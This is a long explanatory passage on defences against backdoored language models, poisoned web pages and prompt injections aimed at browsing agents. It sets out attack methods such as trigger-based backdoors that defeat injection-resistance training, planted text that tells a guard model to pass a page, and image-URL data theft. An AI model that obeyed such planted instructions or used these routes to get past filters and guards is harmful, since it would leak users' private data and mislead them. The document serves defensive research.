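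Blocking a backdoor while the model is in use takes much less work. A developer who knows the trigger can remove it from prompts, but would have to cover variants too, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could set off the planted behaviour. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, removing it would break legitimate requests. If the backdoor produces a fixed command, it's easier to block that command or the web address it contacts. Hu and colleagues, who planted such a command, favour checking an agent's actions before they run.

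Some detectors are designed to catch unknown triggers while a model is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one. Even so, false alarms could far outnumber real attacks if only one prompt in a million contains a trigger.

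*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a speed-up that many systems already have, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. A triggered backdoor makes the main model depart from the draft, so the acceptance rate drops. The method missed only 0.0–0.3% of triggered prompts in the main tests, and most false alarms came from short answers. It fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, which could happen when a developer trains both models on the same poisoned web crawl.

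A false claim about water filters is hard for such detectors to catch, because it needs no trigger and leads to no forbidden command. The developer can add a correction to the instructions that accompany every prompt, or fine-tune the model on accurate comparisons, but only after someone has noticed the claim. If the developer has released the weights publicly, people who have already downloaded them will keep the old model unless they choose to replace it.

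## Defences when a model reads the live web

When planted text is on a web page rather than in a model's weights, the developer can act before it reaches a user. The developer can choose which pages the model reads, check their text, train the model to ignore instructions in them, and limit what the model can do after reading them.

### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack they call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning) on deep-research agents. It requires a page where the attacker can post, so dropping all such pages stops it. Those pages made up 17–23% of the URLs that the three open agents retrieved, so the team checked what a report loses without them. They ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without a block on eight domains that host user-generated content.

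| Average per question | All pages | User-generated sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (higher is more varied) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages. The paper's abstract warns that blocking degrades the reports, but 0.04 points on a five-point scale is a very small loss, though the score may not capture all of the harm. A small language model rated each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and Zhang and colleagues think these ratings mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes up the material it has. They don't measure whether the report is correct, or whether it lacks advice that only other hikers could give. The harm probably varies a lot by subject. Forums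 may matter more for a question about cancelling an internet contract than for one about a medicine.

A fixed list of domains also misses other sites where the public can post, and ordinary sites that have been hacked. It can miss copies too. Tang and colleagues note that articles from the network of paid promoters they studied were copied to sites outside the three platforms they searched.

A developer could select sources within a domain rather than accept or block all of it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Corsi and colleagues, which found that highly institutionalised Reddit communities moderate themselves more, while others consistently upvote material of low credibility. An assistant could use the first kind of community and skip the second, but Zhang and colleagues tested only a complete block.

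Tang and colleagues recommend examining the accounts that post paid articles, because each article reads like an ordinary one. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients, the network's accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks more often than expected by chance. A company can check for this pattern if it has access to the accounts' posting histories. Baidu presumably does on its own platform, Baijiahao, but most outside assistants can access only the finished page.

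### Why light checks miss planted claims

A developer can screen each text that a search returns instead of dropping whole sites. Perplexity filters, which discard improbable text, worked against some older attacks because an optimisation program had assembled the planted text token by token, which left it garbled. The WARP text, however, is fluent. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary user-written snippets with 300 that contained planted text, matched for length, and found that the poisoned ones had lower perplexity. A perplexity filter would therefore keep the advertisements and discard real people's comments. Reversing the filter to discard fluent text wouldn't help much, because the best of three fluency measures had an AUROC of 0.675, where guessing gives 0.5. It would also penalise anyone who writes clearly.

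A language model could judge each snippet instead. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls an agent makes, and checking every page would add 33–61%. The team estimated these increases but didn't measure how many planted texts a judge would catch. It also considered a cheaper, specially trained classifier, but found no labelled collection of planted and honest posts to train one on. Either tool would struggle with the hiking comment, because nothing in its forty words shows that the commenter sells the recommended brand. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove many honest recommendations.

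Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the attack in the finished report. They measured how similar each poisoned report was to a clean report on the same question. The averages were 0.86–0.89, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72–0.80 for clean reports on different questions from the same topic group. The team concludes that a poisoned report is at least as plausible as a clean one, but the comparison almost guarantees this result, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, planting one brand name changes very little of a report, and a system in use has no clean version to compare it with.

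### A guard model for web agents

Planted instructions are easier to detect, because a command addressed to the reader's software is out of place on most pages. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models (4 and 8 billion parameters) to look for such commands while a separate agent browses.

At each step, the agent and the guard receive the same screenshot, page text and user request. The agent chooses its next action while the guard decides whether the page contains an injection. If the guard finds none, the action goes ahead. If it finds one, the system asks the user, and the task ends unless the user approves. The team separated the two jobs because an agent focuses on finishing the task, which makes it a poor judge of whether the page is safe.

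GPT-5 wrote the training web pages on 164 topics in 230 design styles, and the team inserted an instruction at a random place in about half of the examples. The guards first learned to imitate GPT-5's step-by-step reasoning about these pages. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct verdicts. The table shows the larger guard's results on new pages.

| Test | Injections caught | Harmless pages flagged |
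|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pages like those in training | 98.4% | 0 of 500 |
| Fake pop-ups added to popular websites | 90.2% | about 8% |
| VPI-Bench (visible injections) | 87.6% | no harmless pages in the test |
| EIA (injections that try to collect private data) | 93.7% | no harmless pages in the test |

The 8% false-alarm rate follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that Chen and colleagues report for the pop-up test. That rate is high for an agent that opens many pages. If each harmless page had an independent 8% chance of setting off the guard, a task with 20 harmless pages would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster on particular sites, so the real figure should be lower.

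False alarms also matter because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found recognisable planted instructions on about eight in every million crawled pages. On a random sample like theirs, a guard with the pop-up test's error rates would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each injection it caught. The ratio could be much lower in use, because agents don't visit pages at random and attackers choose pages that agents are likely to open. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would cut the ratio to a tenth, while catching 99% of injections instead of 90% would hardly change it.

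Neither version of Meta's Prompt Guard struck a good balance between catching injections and leaving harmless pages alone. On the synthetic pages, the first version caught 93.4% of the injections, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages. The second version flagged about 1% of the harmless pages but caught only 2.6% of the injections.

The team then connected its guard to complete agents. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 84–97% of cases against an agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro, depending on the website, and in 17–37% against one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the larger guard, the rates fell to zero for the Gemini agent and at most 1.7% for the Claude agent. Warning the agents in their system prompts did little, and on one site the success rate was higher with the warning (42.2%) than without it (31.7%). The guard missed about one in eight VPI-Bench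 examples when tested alone, so the near-zero rates may reflect the several chances it had to catch each multi-step attack. The rates also depend on how users respond to the system's approval requests, because someone who approves every request will let the attack through.

The guard took 3.2 seconds per step, while the agents took 5.4–7.7 seconds to choose an action, so running both at once added no delay. The developer still has to pay for a second model. The guard also slightly reduced the share of ordinary shopping and map tasks that agents completed. The drop was larger for shopping, where tasks are longer. Letting the user dismiss a single false alarm recovered part of the loss.

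Chen and colleagues also planted a line telling the guard to declare the page safe. The two guards still caught at least 90% of the injections in every test, and all of them on VPI-Bench, probably because such a line is an obvious warning sign. But the researchers used only one fixed sentence, and an attacker with a copy of the guard could test many wordings in private and use one that passes.

A guard also needs to examine the same version of the page that the agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues found that models follow planted instructions more often after a converter strips out the markup. A guard that checks the page before conversion could use the cues in the markup, but it would miss anything that changes during conversion.

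### Answering from each page separately

Some retrieval defences come with a mathematical guarantee. They limit how much any one page can affect the answer, without trying to judge which pages are bad. In the simplest version, the model answers the question several times, each time from a single page, and a program counts the answers as votes. The model must read each page alone because an instruction on one page could otherwise change how it treats the others.

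Suppose that v pages support the leading answer and u pages support the next most common one. An attacker who controls m of the pages can at most turn m votes for the leader into votes for its rival, which narrows the gap by 2m. No wording on those m pages can therefore change the outcome if

v − u > 2m

If seven of ten pages state that a brand's filters are safe in the cold and two state that they crack, the gap is five, so any two bad pages could not change the answer. The same test works when the count already includes the attacker's pages, so a system can apply it to every question without knowing which pages are bad.

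RobustRAG, a method for retrieval-augmented generation, extends this principle to longer answers. One version collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that enough passages support, and has the model write a final answer from them. The guarantee covers only the influence of bad pages, so the answer can still be wrong if the other pages are wrong or the model misreads them.

The loss of accuracy depends on the question. A widely reported fact easily gets enough votes, but a fact that appears on only one page is outvoted, however reliable the page is. If a question requires combining a price from one page with a weight from another, neither page alone contains the answer. The method also needs at least one model call per page, or about a dozen for a typical Co-STORM question.

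Voting would stop the basic WARP attack because only one page names the invented product. But it would also exclude a good small manufacturer that only one reviewer has covered. People looking for recommendations often want to find such manufacturers, so voting suits factual questions better.

Its main weakness is its assumption about the number of bad pages. Luo and Chen altered three of ten pages in some of their tests, and to withstand that, the correct answer would need a lead of at least seven votes. Paid campaigns can affect a larger share of the pages. Wenxin cited 98 references in its answers about road bikes, and Tang and colleagues found that the titles of 51 contained the promoted brand or the hierarchy its campaign had invented. A vote among those pages could confirm the advertising. Counting each website or author only once would remove plain copies, but not articles from hundreds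 of separate accounts. In a data void, a search may return no trustworthy pages to count.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

Developers also train models to keep following the user's instructions when outside text contains a command. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this model hardening. The company used an automated system to generate injections aimed at obtaining private information, and fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios in which the correct response was to ignore the injection and finish the user's task.

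Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* sets a demanding test for these attacks. The attacker writes the injection without seeing the user's conversation, and the injection must extract sensitive information from many different conversations, rather than just make the model produce an unwanted sentence.

Google tests its models with attacks that improve through trial and error. One of them, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates candidate injections, tries them on the model, drops the failures and refines the promising ones. SecurityWeek reported that in an email scenario, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the results show that resistance can improve substantially between generations, even though the persistent attack still succeeded more than half the time.

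Attackers can also weaken other defences by trial and error. SecurityBrief reports that the defences Google evaluated, including several from outside researchers, greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks but did worse against attackers who adapted to them. The same has happened repeatedly with published defences, so a test that uses only attacks written before the defence existed is likely to overstate the protection.

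The number of attempts can change a result completely, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests.) VentureBeat gives these figures from the card, which appeared in February 2026:

| Where the agent worked | Safeguards added | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | no | 0% | 0% |
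| Graphical interface, with extended thinking | no | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with extended thinking | yes | – | 57.1% |

Some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and come close to 100% long before the 200th. That didn't happen. The safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts.

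Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in an outside test. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack the models in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives attackers' success rate against that model as 0.1% with one attempt, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6 and 14% against Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero with 100 attempts.

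TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. Planted web text reaches a model the second way, so a low overall failure rate could understate the risk from it if the rate combines both kinds of attack.

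A near-zero score can also mean that the attacks in a benchmark are too weak. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to succeed against that model. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but one working attack shows that the model isn't fully resistant.

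None of this training targets false claims. A model that learns to ignore commands on web pages must still use the facts on them, or search would be pointless. The comment about cracked filters is presented as a fact, so this training does not teach a model to ignore it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The remaining defence is to assume that some injection will get through and limit the damage it can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that compares water filters needs to search the web but not to read the user's email. If it can't open the inbox, a planted instruction can't make it forward the user's messages.

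Google uses several restrictions of this kind in Gemini. It also uses classifiers to detect malicious instructions and adds reminders to the prompt to stick to the user's task. Gemini asks the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting calendar events. It removes suspicious links from its answers and doesn't display images from external addresses. The image rule prevents one kind of data theft, in which an injection makes an assistant write an image address containing private text. When the app loads the image, it sends the full address to the attacker's server, without the user clicking anything. Google publishes no success rates for these measures.

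Asking users to confirm an action works only if they read what they are approving. Users learn to click without looking when a system asks too often, but risky actions go unchecked if it asks too rarely. Asking only before payments, deletions and messages to new recipients would interrupt people less than asking whenever a guard model flags a page.

A stricter design keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. In CaMeL, the best-known version, one model receives the user's request but not the web pages. It writes a short program, for example to search for winter filters, find the most recommended one and email its name to the user's hiking partner. A second model reads the pages but has no tools and can only return values for the program to use, such as a brand name. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from outside, and checks them against security rules before each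 action. If a page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the program has no step for sending them, and the model reading the page can't add one. Databases use a similar method, fixing the structure of a query before inserting what a visitor typed.

The design makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks an agent to follow the set-up guide on a web page, the actions depend on what the page says, so a program written in advance can't specify them. Someone also has to write the security rules. Stricter rules let fewer harmful values through but lead to more requests for approval.

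Restrictions enforced outside the model can also stop a backdoor, because they block an action regardless of what caused it. If the agent's computer can't contact unknown servers, the download command that Hu and colleagues planted fails whether the model learned it in training or read it on a web page.

Separating the two models is less reliable against backdoors than against injections. If Hu's rare-string trigger is on a web page, only the model without tools sees it. But the ordinary-string trigger, a file path, can be in the user's request. The model that writes the program would then see it and could include the harmful command as a planned step. Only a rule against that command or a limit on network access would stop the attack.

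None of these restrictions stops a false answer, because the user asked the agent for an answer. The same can happen with an action. If the user asks an agent to buy the best winter filter, the CaMeL program will contain a purchase, and the planted comment may determine the brand. A security rule could require the user's approval because the brand name came from the web, but the user would have little reason to refuse a filter that the agent has just recommended.

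### Cleaning up after an attack

Recovery from planted web text is usually quicker than recovery from poisoned training data because the model's weights haven't changed. Once someone notices the planted comment, the assistant's developer can immediately protect its users by blocking the page in its own search tool. A moderator can protect everyone by deleting the comment, but this takes longer to work. Zhang and colleagues point out that a search index lags behind the live web, so a search engine may keep returning a snippet with the deleted words until its crawler revisits the thread. Any copy of the page in an assistant's cache also has to expire or be deleted.

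Somebody has to notice the comment first, and that can take years. Zhang and colleagues describe a single editor who created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. The articles went undetected for more than a decade.

To find out which users received the false claim, a developer needs a record of every page the assistant retrieved, because its reports may not cite all of them. In the test with one altered snippet, STORM cited the page in 72.5% of the runs that received the planted text, and OmniThink in 60.0%. A search of the citations alone would have missed the remaining runs.

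Saved memory can keep planted text in use after the original page is gone. Many agents store notes during a task, as Co-STORM does with its findings, and some keep them for later sessions. An assistant with long-term memory might read a forum thread containing the planted claim that one brand's filters crack in the cold, and save the claim as a note. Deleting the thread wouldn't change the note, and months later it could look like something the user had told the assistant.

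A saved instruction is more dangerous than a saved claim, because the agent may read it at the start of every session, including sessions in which it has more tools. Developers can reduce this risk by storing the source of each note and treating notes from web pages as untrusted whenever the agent reads them again. Storing the source also lets them delete everything that came from a bad page, when they might otherwise have to erase every note made since the agent first opened it.

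Cleaning up the text doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent sent a user's password to a stranger, the user still has to change the password.

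## Whether curation and retrieval filtering should be designed together

A model can learn a backdoor in training, and a web page it reads months later can trigger it. A developer who filters training data and retrieved pages with two unconnected systems may miss such an attack, because each system examines only one part of the attack.

### Attacks that combine training and retrieval

Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside text. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoned data could defeat that training. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Each poisoned example contained a user's instruction, followed by a second, harmless instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase. The models learned to answer the second instruction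 and ignore the user's.

The team then applied one of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign. Both fine-tune the model on examples, about 20,000 in this study, in which outside text contains an injected instruction and the correct response answers only the user. SecAlign also trains the model away from responses that follow the injection. In the main test, the injected instruction was to output a phishing address, and an attack succeeded if the address appeared in the answer. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models.

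| Injection | With StruQ | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary kinds, no trigger | 0–39.4% | 0–0.4% |
| Between two copies of the trigger | 96.4–100% | 97.8–98.2% |

The trigger also worked with other instructions. When the injection was a simple question, the models answered it in 90–99% of trials despite the defences. Models with a system prompt instruction to keep a password secret revealed it in 59–89% of trials.

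The phishing attack on one model worked about as well with 0.5% of the examples poisoned as with 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% with StruQ. So defensive training can overcome a weak backdoor, but it failed against the stronger ones here. Souly and colleagues almost removed their language-switching backdoor with at most 2,000 opposing examples, which suggests that the number of opposing examples matters less than how firmly the model learned the backdoor.

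An attacker can poison fine-tuning data by sharing a tainted dataset or working as a paid labeller, but not by commenting on a web forum. The experiment therefore doesn't show that web text in pretraining data could have the same effect.

The rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted starts in pretraining, and an attacker can set it off from a web page. The team simulated this by putting the trigger in a short block of context, such as a log excerpt or chat message, attached to an ordinary terminal task. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on about a tenth of requests, with 32 tries per request. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries.

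An ordinary injection has to contain the attacker's instruction, but this one needs only ten unusual punctuation marks. A live filter that looks for commands would miss it, and the training documents that state the rule read like routine technical notes. A developer who compared the two sets of text might notice that a string on a newly opened page also appears beside a download command in thousands of training documents. Nobody appears to have tested such a comparison. A retrieval system could also stop this particular trigger by deleting unusual characters, which requires no knowledge of the training data.

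Filtering one route also leaves the other open. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing dangerous knowledge from a model's pretraining data can't stop the model from using the same information when it is retrieved. Circuit-breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, could stop this, and using both defences worked best across the attacks tested. The study concerned dangerous knowledge, not planted text, and its two defences shared no data. It therefore supports having defences at both stages but doesn't show that they should be connected.

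### What the two filters could share

The hiking thread can enter a training crawl and turn up in a user's search on the same day. If a scan of Common Crawl finds a planted instruction on a page, that page is both a candidate training document and a page that agents may open. Using one scan for both purposes would save money. Running a detection model on a whole crawl was too expensive for Khodayari and colleagues, and a company that does pay for it will want to use the results as widely as it can.

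Connecting the curation and live filters could also help detect manipulation that is visible only across many pages. Suppose the seller posts reworded versions of the claim about cracked filters in 300 forums over one weekend. A live filter that checks one thread finds one plausible comment, but comparing pages across the crawl would reveal 300 similar comments that recommend the same brand and first appeared within days of each other. The developer could store that finding for the live filter to look up whenever an agent opens one of the threads.

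*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that uses this kind of evidence in collections of captioned images. Poisoned examples must push a model in a common direction to have an effect, so the filter searches the whole collection for patterns shared by many examples. Across 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a variety of attacks and kept more clean data than some competing defences. But attackers who adapt to it remain a problem, and it also removes harmless examples from collections that contain no poison. A text version would have similar trouble if many hikers recommended a good new water filter in the same month.

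Live browsing could also help the developer curate training data. When someone reports that a page misled an assistant, the developer could search the training collection for copies. An agent that opens a page for a user receives the version the site shows to agents, and comparing that version with the crawler's copy could expose some cloaking that a scan of the archive can't detect. Many honest pages also change between visits, so a difference would only be a reason to look more closely. The developer would also have to leave out pages that contain a user's private information.

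### What Google and OpenAI already share

Google already uses its search crawler, Googlebot, to supply training data. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's (2025) ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly, Google pretrains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, which draws on a repository of public pages that Googlebot has visited in recent months. Google's AI Overviews also summarise pages that Google Search returns.

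Google has also considered using Search's assessments of pages to weight its training data. Briefly's *Google Used Search Signals & Data To Train Gemini AI Models* quotes an internal email about training Gemini, in which one employee expected search signals to help "upweight good authoritative pages and downweight the spammy untrustable ones". Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025) reports, citing trial testimony, that Google does use search data and signals in training Gemini. Haynes, who summarised the court's findings on AI, adds that Google does not train Gemini on users' clicks and queries. She also describes FastSearch, which uses some of Search's ranking signals to pick a short list of pages for Gemini's live answers. Some judgements about page quality may therefore affect both Gemini's training and its retrieval.

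Google's planning draft *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024) proposes different rules for different uses of the same crawl. It suggests training a small model for Search on text that Google's filters had removed from the common corpus. The draft lists the reason for removal as "GE", which probably means the Google-Extended opt-out. It therefore treats collecting a page and deciding how to use it as separate steps, but for reasons of permission rather than safety.

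OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a live security check that uses crawl records. An injection can trick an agent into loading a web address that contains private data, which then appears in the attacker's server logs. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the system checks whether a separate crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. If not, the agent must try another site or the user must approve the visit. The crawler has no access to conversations, so its index is unlikely to contain an address that includes private data from one.

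The check doesn't assess the page's content. The hiking thread would pass, as would any other public page with planted text that the crawler had found. OpenAI doesn't say whether the index shares anything with its training data. Google, which scanned Common Crawl for live injections, doesn't say whether it used the results to clean training data. Both companies have most of the components of a joint system, but neither describes a shared record of planted text.

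### Why one filter may not suit both jobs

The two filters often receive different text from the same page. In Graf and colleagues' test, the extraction tool dropped 28% of planted comments, but an agent that reads the whole page would still receive them. An agent may also read headers or script-generated text that never reaches the training data. A page that passes the training-data filter may therefore still be unsafe for an agent.

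A developer could store the raw response and a browser-rendered copy of every page, but rendering takes time. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page to load when they checked whether text was visible. At that pace, 1.2 billion pages would take about 1,140 years of browser time, or six weeks with 10,000 browsers running at once. Rendering only the pages that agents often open or that a faster test has flagged would be more practical.

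Many companies also don't control both filters. A small firm that builds an assistant from someone else's model and someone else's search service can't inspect the training data and may receive only snippets from the search service. According to Haynes, OpenAI built its own index after having quality problems with outside search providers, but few firms can afford to do that.

Companies could share page records, but a leak would help attackers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* lists data that Google would have to give competitors under the monopoly judgment. The data includes when Google first found each page, when it last crawled it, and the page's spam score. Google objects, partly because it expects harm if somebody leaks or hacks the data. A spammer with the scores could learn which pages pass and copy them.

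If curation and retrieval filtering share a classifier, content that it misses can also get through both. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar weakness in systems that forecast events from news articles. The systems average the results of ten agents or eight runs, but all of them use the same search, so a single fake article can reach every one. Filtering the retrieved passages, or isolating them as RobustRAG does, gave only partial protection and had serious drawbacks.

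The effect of a shared blind spot depends on whether an attack must get past one filter or both. Suppose each filter misses 10% of planted texts. A false claim about water filters can spread through either route, so if the two filters make independent errors, it gets past at least one of them 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). A single classifier used on both routes would miss it only 10% of the time. But an attack like Hu's must pass both filters. Independent filters would let it through 1% of the time (0.1²), but a shared one could let it through up to 10% of the time. Both estimates for this attack treat each half as one text, although the training half needs many documents. The two halves also look different, so even a shared classifier might not miss both.

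These figures assume the attacker can't adapt. On the live web, the seller can keep rewording a comment until it gets through. If the training filter uses the same classifier, that wording will probably pass there too, and the seller can post it on thousands of pages without waiting for a new model. These tests are noisy, because an assistant may ignore a comment that its filter accepted. They add little for open pipelines, since attackers can already run the published filters themselves. No experiment has measured how much a live filter would reveal about a private training filter.

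The two stages may also need to treat the same text in opposite ways. StruQ and SecAlign need examples of injected instructions for training, while a retrieval filter should remove them. This is a reason to keep labelled attacks in a separate post-training set rather than leave them unmarked in billions of pretraining documents.

### What errors cost on each route

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in about eight of every million crawled pages. Suppose a filter catches 99% of such pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million pages, it would flag about eight correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The table applies the same filter to training data and to live searches in which the model reads 20 pages per question.

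| | One million training pages | One million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contain, or lead to, a planted instruction | 8 | about 160 |
| Lose at least one harmless page | 1,000 (0.1%) | about 19,800 (2%) |

The per-question figures are calculated as if the 20 pages were a random sample of the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer planted instructions on the most popular sites, so ordinary searches may return them less often. But attackers choose pages that agents are likely to open.

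Losing 0.1% of pages hardly matters in training, because curation already discards most of the crawl. But the wrongly removed pages may not be a random sample. Google's phrase search mostly matched pages that discuss prompt injection, and a filter that made the same mistake could remove much of what a model would otherwise learn about the subject. In retrieval, losing one page in 20 is often harmless too, since another page may contain the same fact, but it does harm when the lost page is the only good source.

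A simple rule helps to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a flagged page really contains planted text, M the harm from letting such a page through, and F the harm from dropping an innocent page. Dropping the page is worthwhile if

pM > (1 − p)F

With eight correct flags for every 1,000 wrong ones, this requires M to be more than about 125 times F. In pretraining, a single missed instruction does almost no harm, because the model doesn't obey it. In retrieval, M depends on what the agent can do. If models follow 3.9% of planted instructions, as they did with plain text in Khodayari's tests, the filter is worthwhile only if an instruction that is followed does more than about 3,200 times as much harm as a lost page. A demand for random numbers in a summary wouldn't do that much harm, but an instruction to forward someone's inbox could. It can therefore make sense to drop a flagged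 page for an agent with email access but keep it for an assistant that only writes summaries.

A filter that searches only for fixed phrases can raise fewer false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for such phrases and found 20,350 matching pages, 48% of which contained planted instructions. The rest amount to about nine false alarms per million pages searched, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. Nobody knows what share of planted instructions the phrases caught. Checking the matches more carefully, as Google did, would take too long while a user waits for an answer. A practical benefit of sharing would be that a developer could check matches on crawled pages in advance and store the results for the live filter.

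This example covers only recognisable instructions. Nobody knows how many pages contain planted false claims, or how to detect them with close to 99% recall, so a comparable calculation isn't possible for the hiking comment.

### Shared records with separate decisions

A developer could share information about pages without using one filter for everything. The crawler and the live retrieval tool would write to a common record. For each version of a page, it would hold the time of the visit, which program made it, and a fingerprint of the raw response. For each passage, it would hold the date when it first appeared, whether a visitor or the site's owner wrote it, and any similar text elsewhere. The training and retrieval teams would then apply their own rules and thresholds, as in these examples:

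| What the record contains | Possible training decision | Possible retrieval decision |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor's comment that is a week old | wait for a later crawl | show it, marked as recent and unconfirmed |
| A hidden instruction to AI agents | remove it and save a labelled copy | remove it before the model reads the page |
| The same claim in 300 forums | keep a few copies | count it as one source |
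| Different versions for crawlers and agents | leave the page out | read it without access to private data |

Delaying a comment by three months does little harm in training, because a new model takes months to build anyway, but a user who asks about a trail closure needs today's comment. A comment's age is probably the clearest example of a signal that is useful in both training and retrieval but should not lead to the same decision in both.

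The design addresses some of the objections to a single filter. Separate classifiers would be less likely to miss the same attacks, and an attacker who got past the live filter would learn less about the training filter. The design could also handle hidden text if the record includes the raw response as well as the extracted text. It wouldn't help a firm that rents both its model and its search, unless its suppliers agreed to share some of the record.

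Attackers could also manipulate the record. Sellers can add links to established threads, and attackers can buy expired domains with long, legitimate histories. A page's age is therefore weak evidence about new text on it, so the record has to date each passage. Even then, the stored result can become outdated, because planted text can disappear within months. A live filter should apply a stored flag only if the flagged text is still on the page.

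The seller could also exploit a shared flag by posting an obvious injection under a rival's product review, hoping that the developer will remove the whole page from both training and search. Removing only the injected passage would avoid most of the damage, but extraction tools don't always detect where a comment begins and ends.

This design is inferred from studies of its parts. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between separate filters and any joint design, so the claim that shared records would reduce attacks at a reasonable cost is untested.

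### An experiment to compare the designs

Researchers could make the comparison offline with existing tools. Graf and colleagues have released code for inserting comments into archived pages and tracking them through a curation pipeline, and Hu and colleagues have released the code for their backdoor experiments, which used a public web collection. A team could take two crawls of the same sites several months apart, keep the raw responses, and build a private copy of the web that both a training pipeline and a search-using agent could read.

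They would add three kinds of planted text: false claims about invented brands, instructions to browsing agents, and a combined attack with prose rules on some pages and the rare trigger on others. The planted command should do something harmless, such as create an empty file. The team would then compare four arrangements:

- the ordinary curation and retrieval systems, with no added filter;
- separate filters that share nothing;
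- one classifier with one threshold for both routes;
- shared records with separate classifiers and thresholds.

The last three arrangements should have the same labelled examples and computing budget. Otherwise, the one with shared records might do better only because it received more data. The team should also set the filters to lose the same share of harmless text, for example 0.1% of harmless training pages and at least one harmless page in 2% of questions, because a filter can always catch more attacks by discarding more of the web.

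The attacker should be allowed to test wording against the live system a varying number of times, such as 0, 10, 100 or 1,000, before planting the best version in the training crawl. If a shared classifier leaks useful information, attacks on the training route should improve faster with practice under the shared classifier than under the other arrangements. This would be the first measurement of that objection, which so far rests only on reasoning.

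Training would be the largest expense. Graf's largest model took 288 chip-hours, which scales up to about 1,700 for one of Hu's 4B models. Testing four arrangements at four levels of practice, with five random seeds each, would require 80 models, or about 136,000 chip-hours. Five seeds may not be enough, because the rare trigger's success rate varied widely between seeds in Hu's experiments.

The team could use less compute by counting how many planted documents survive each arrangement, then training models at five representative doses. With five seeds per dose, that would take 25 models and about 43,000 chip-hours. The results would apply to all the arrangements only if the surviving documents were equally effective, so the team would need to check this by training a few models on the documents that actually survived. It could run the retrieval tests on the finished models, recording how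 often a planted page reached the agent, how often the agent repeated the claim or followed the instruction, and how often the combined attack worked.

The questions should include some that only one page can answer, since those show the harm done when a filter wrongly flags a page. The team should also repeat part of the test in a language with little web text. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily fill a large share of such a language's web, and honest pages that a filter removes would be harder to replace.

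Shared records would justify their cost if they made the combined attack, or attacks through either route alone, succeed less often with the same false-alarm rate as separate filters. If that reduction disappeared once the attacker had 100 practice attempts, a developer would do better to keep the filters separate and spend the money on limiting what agents can do.
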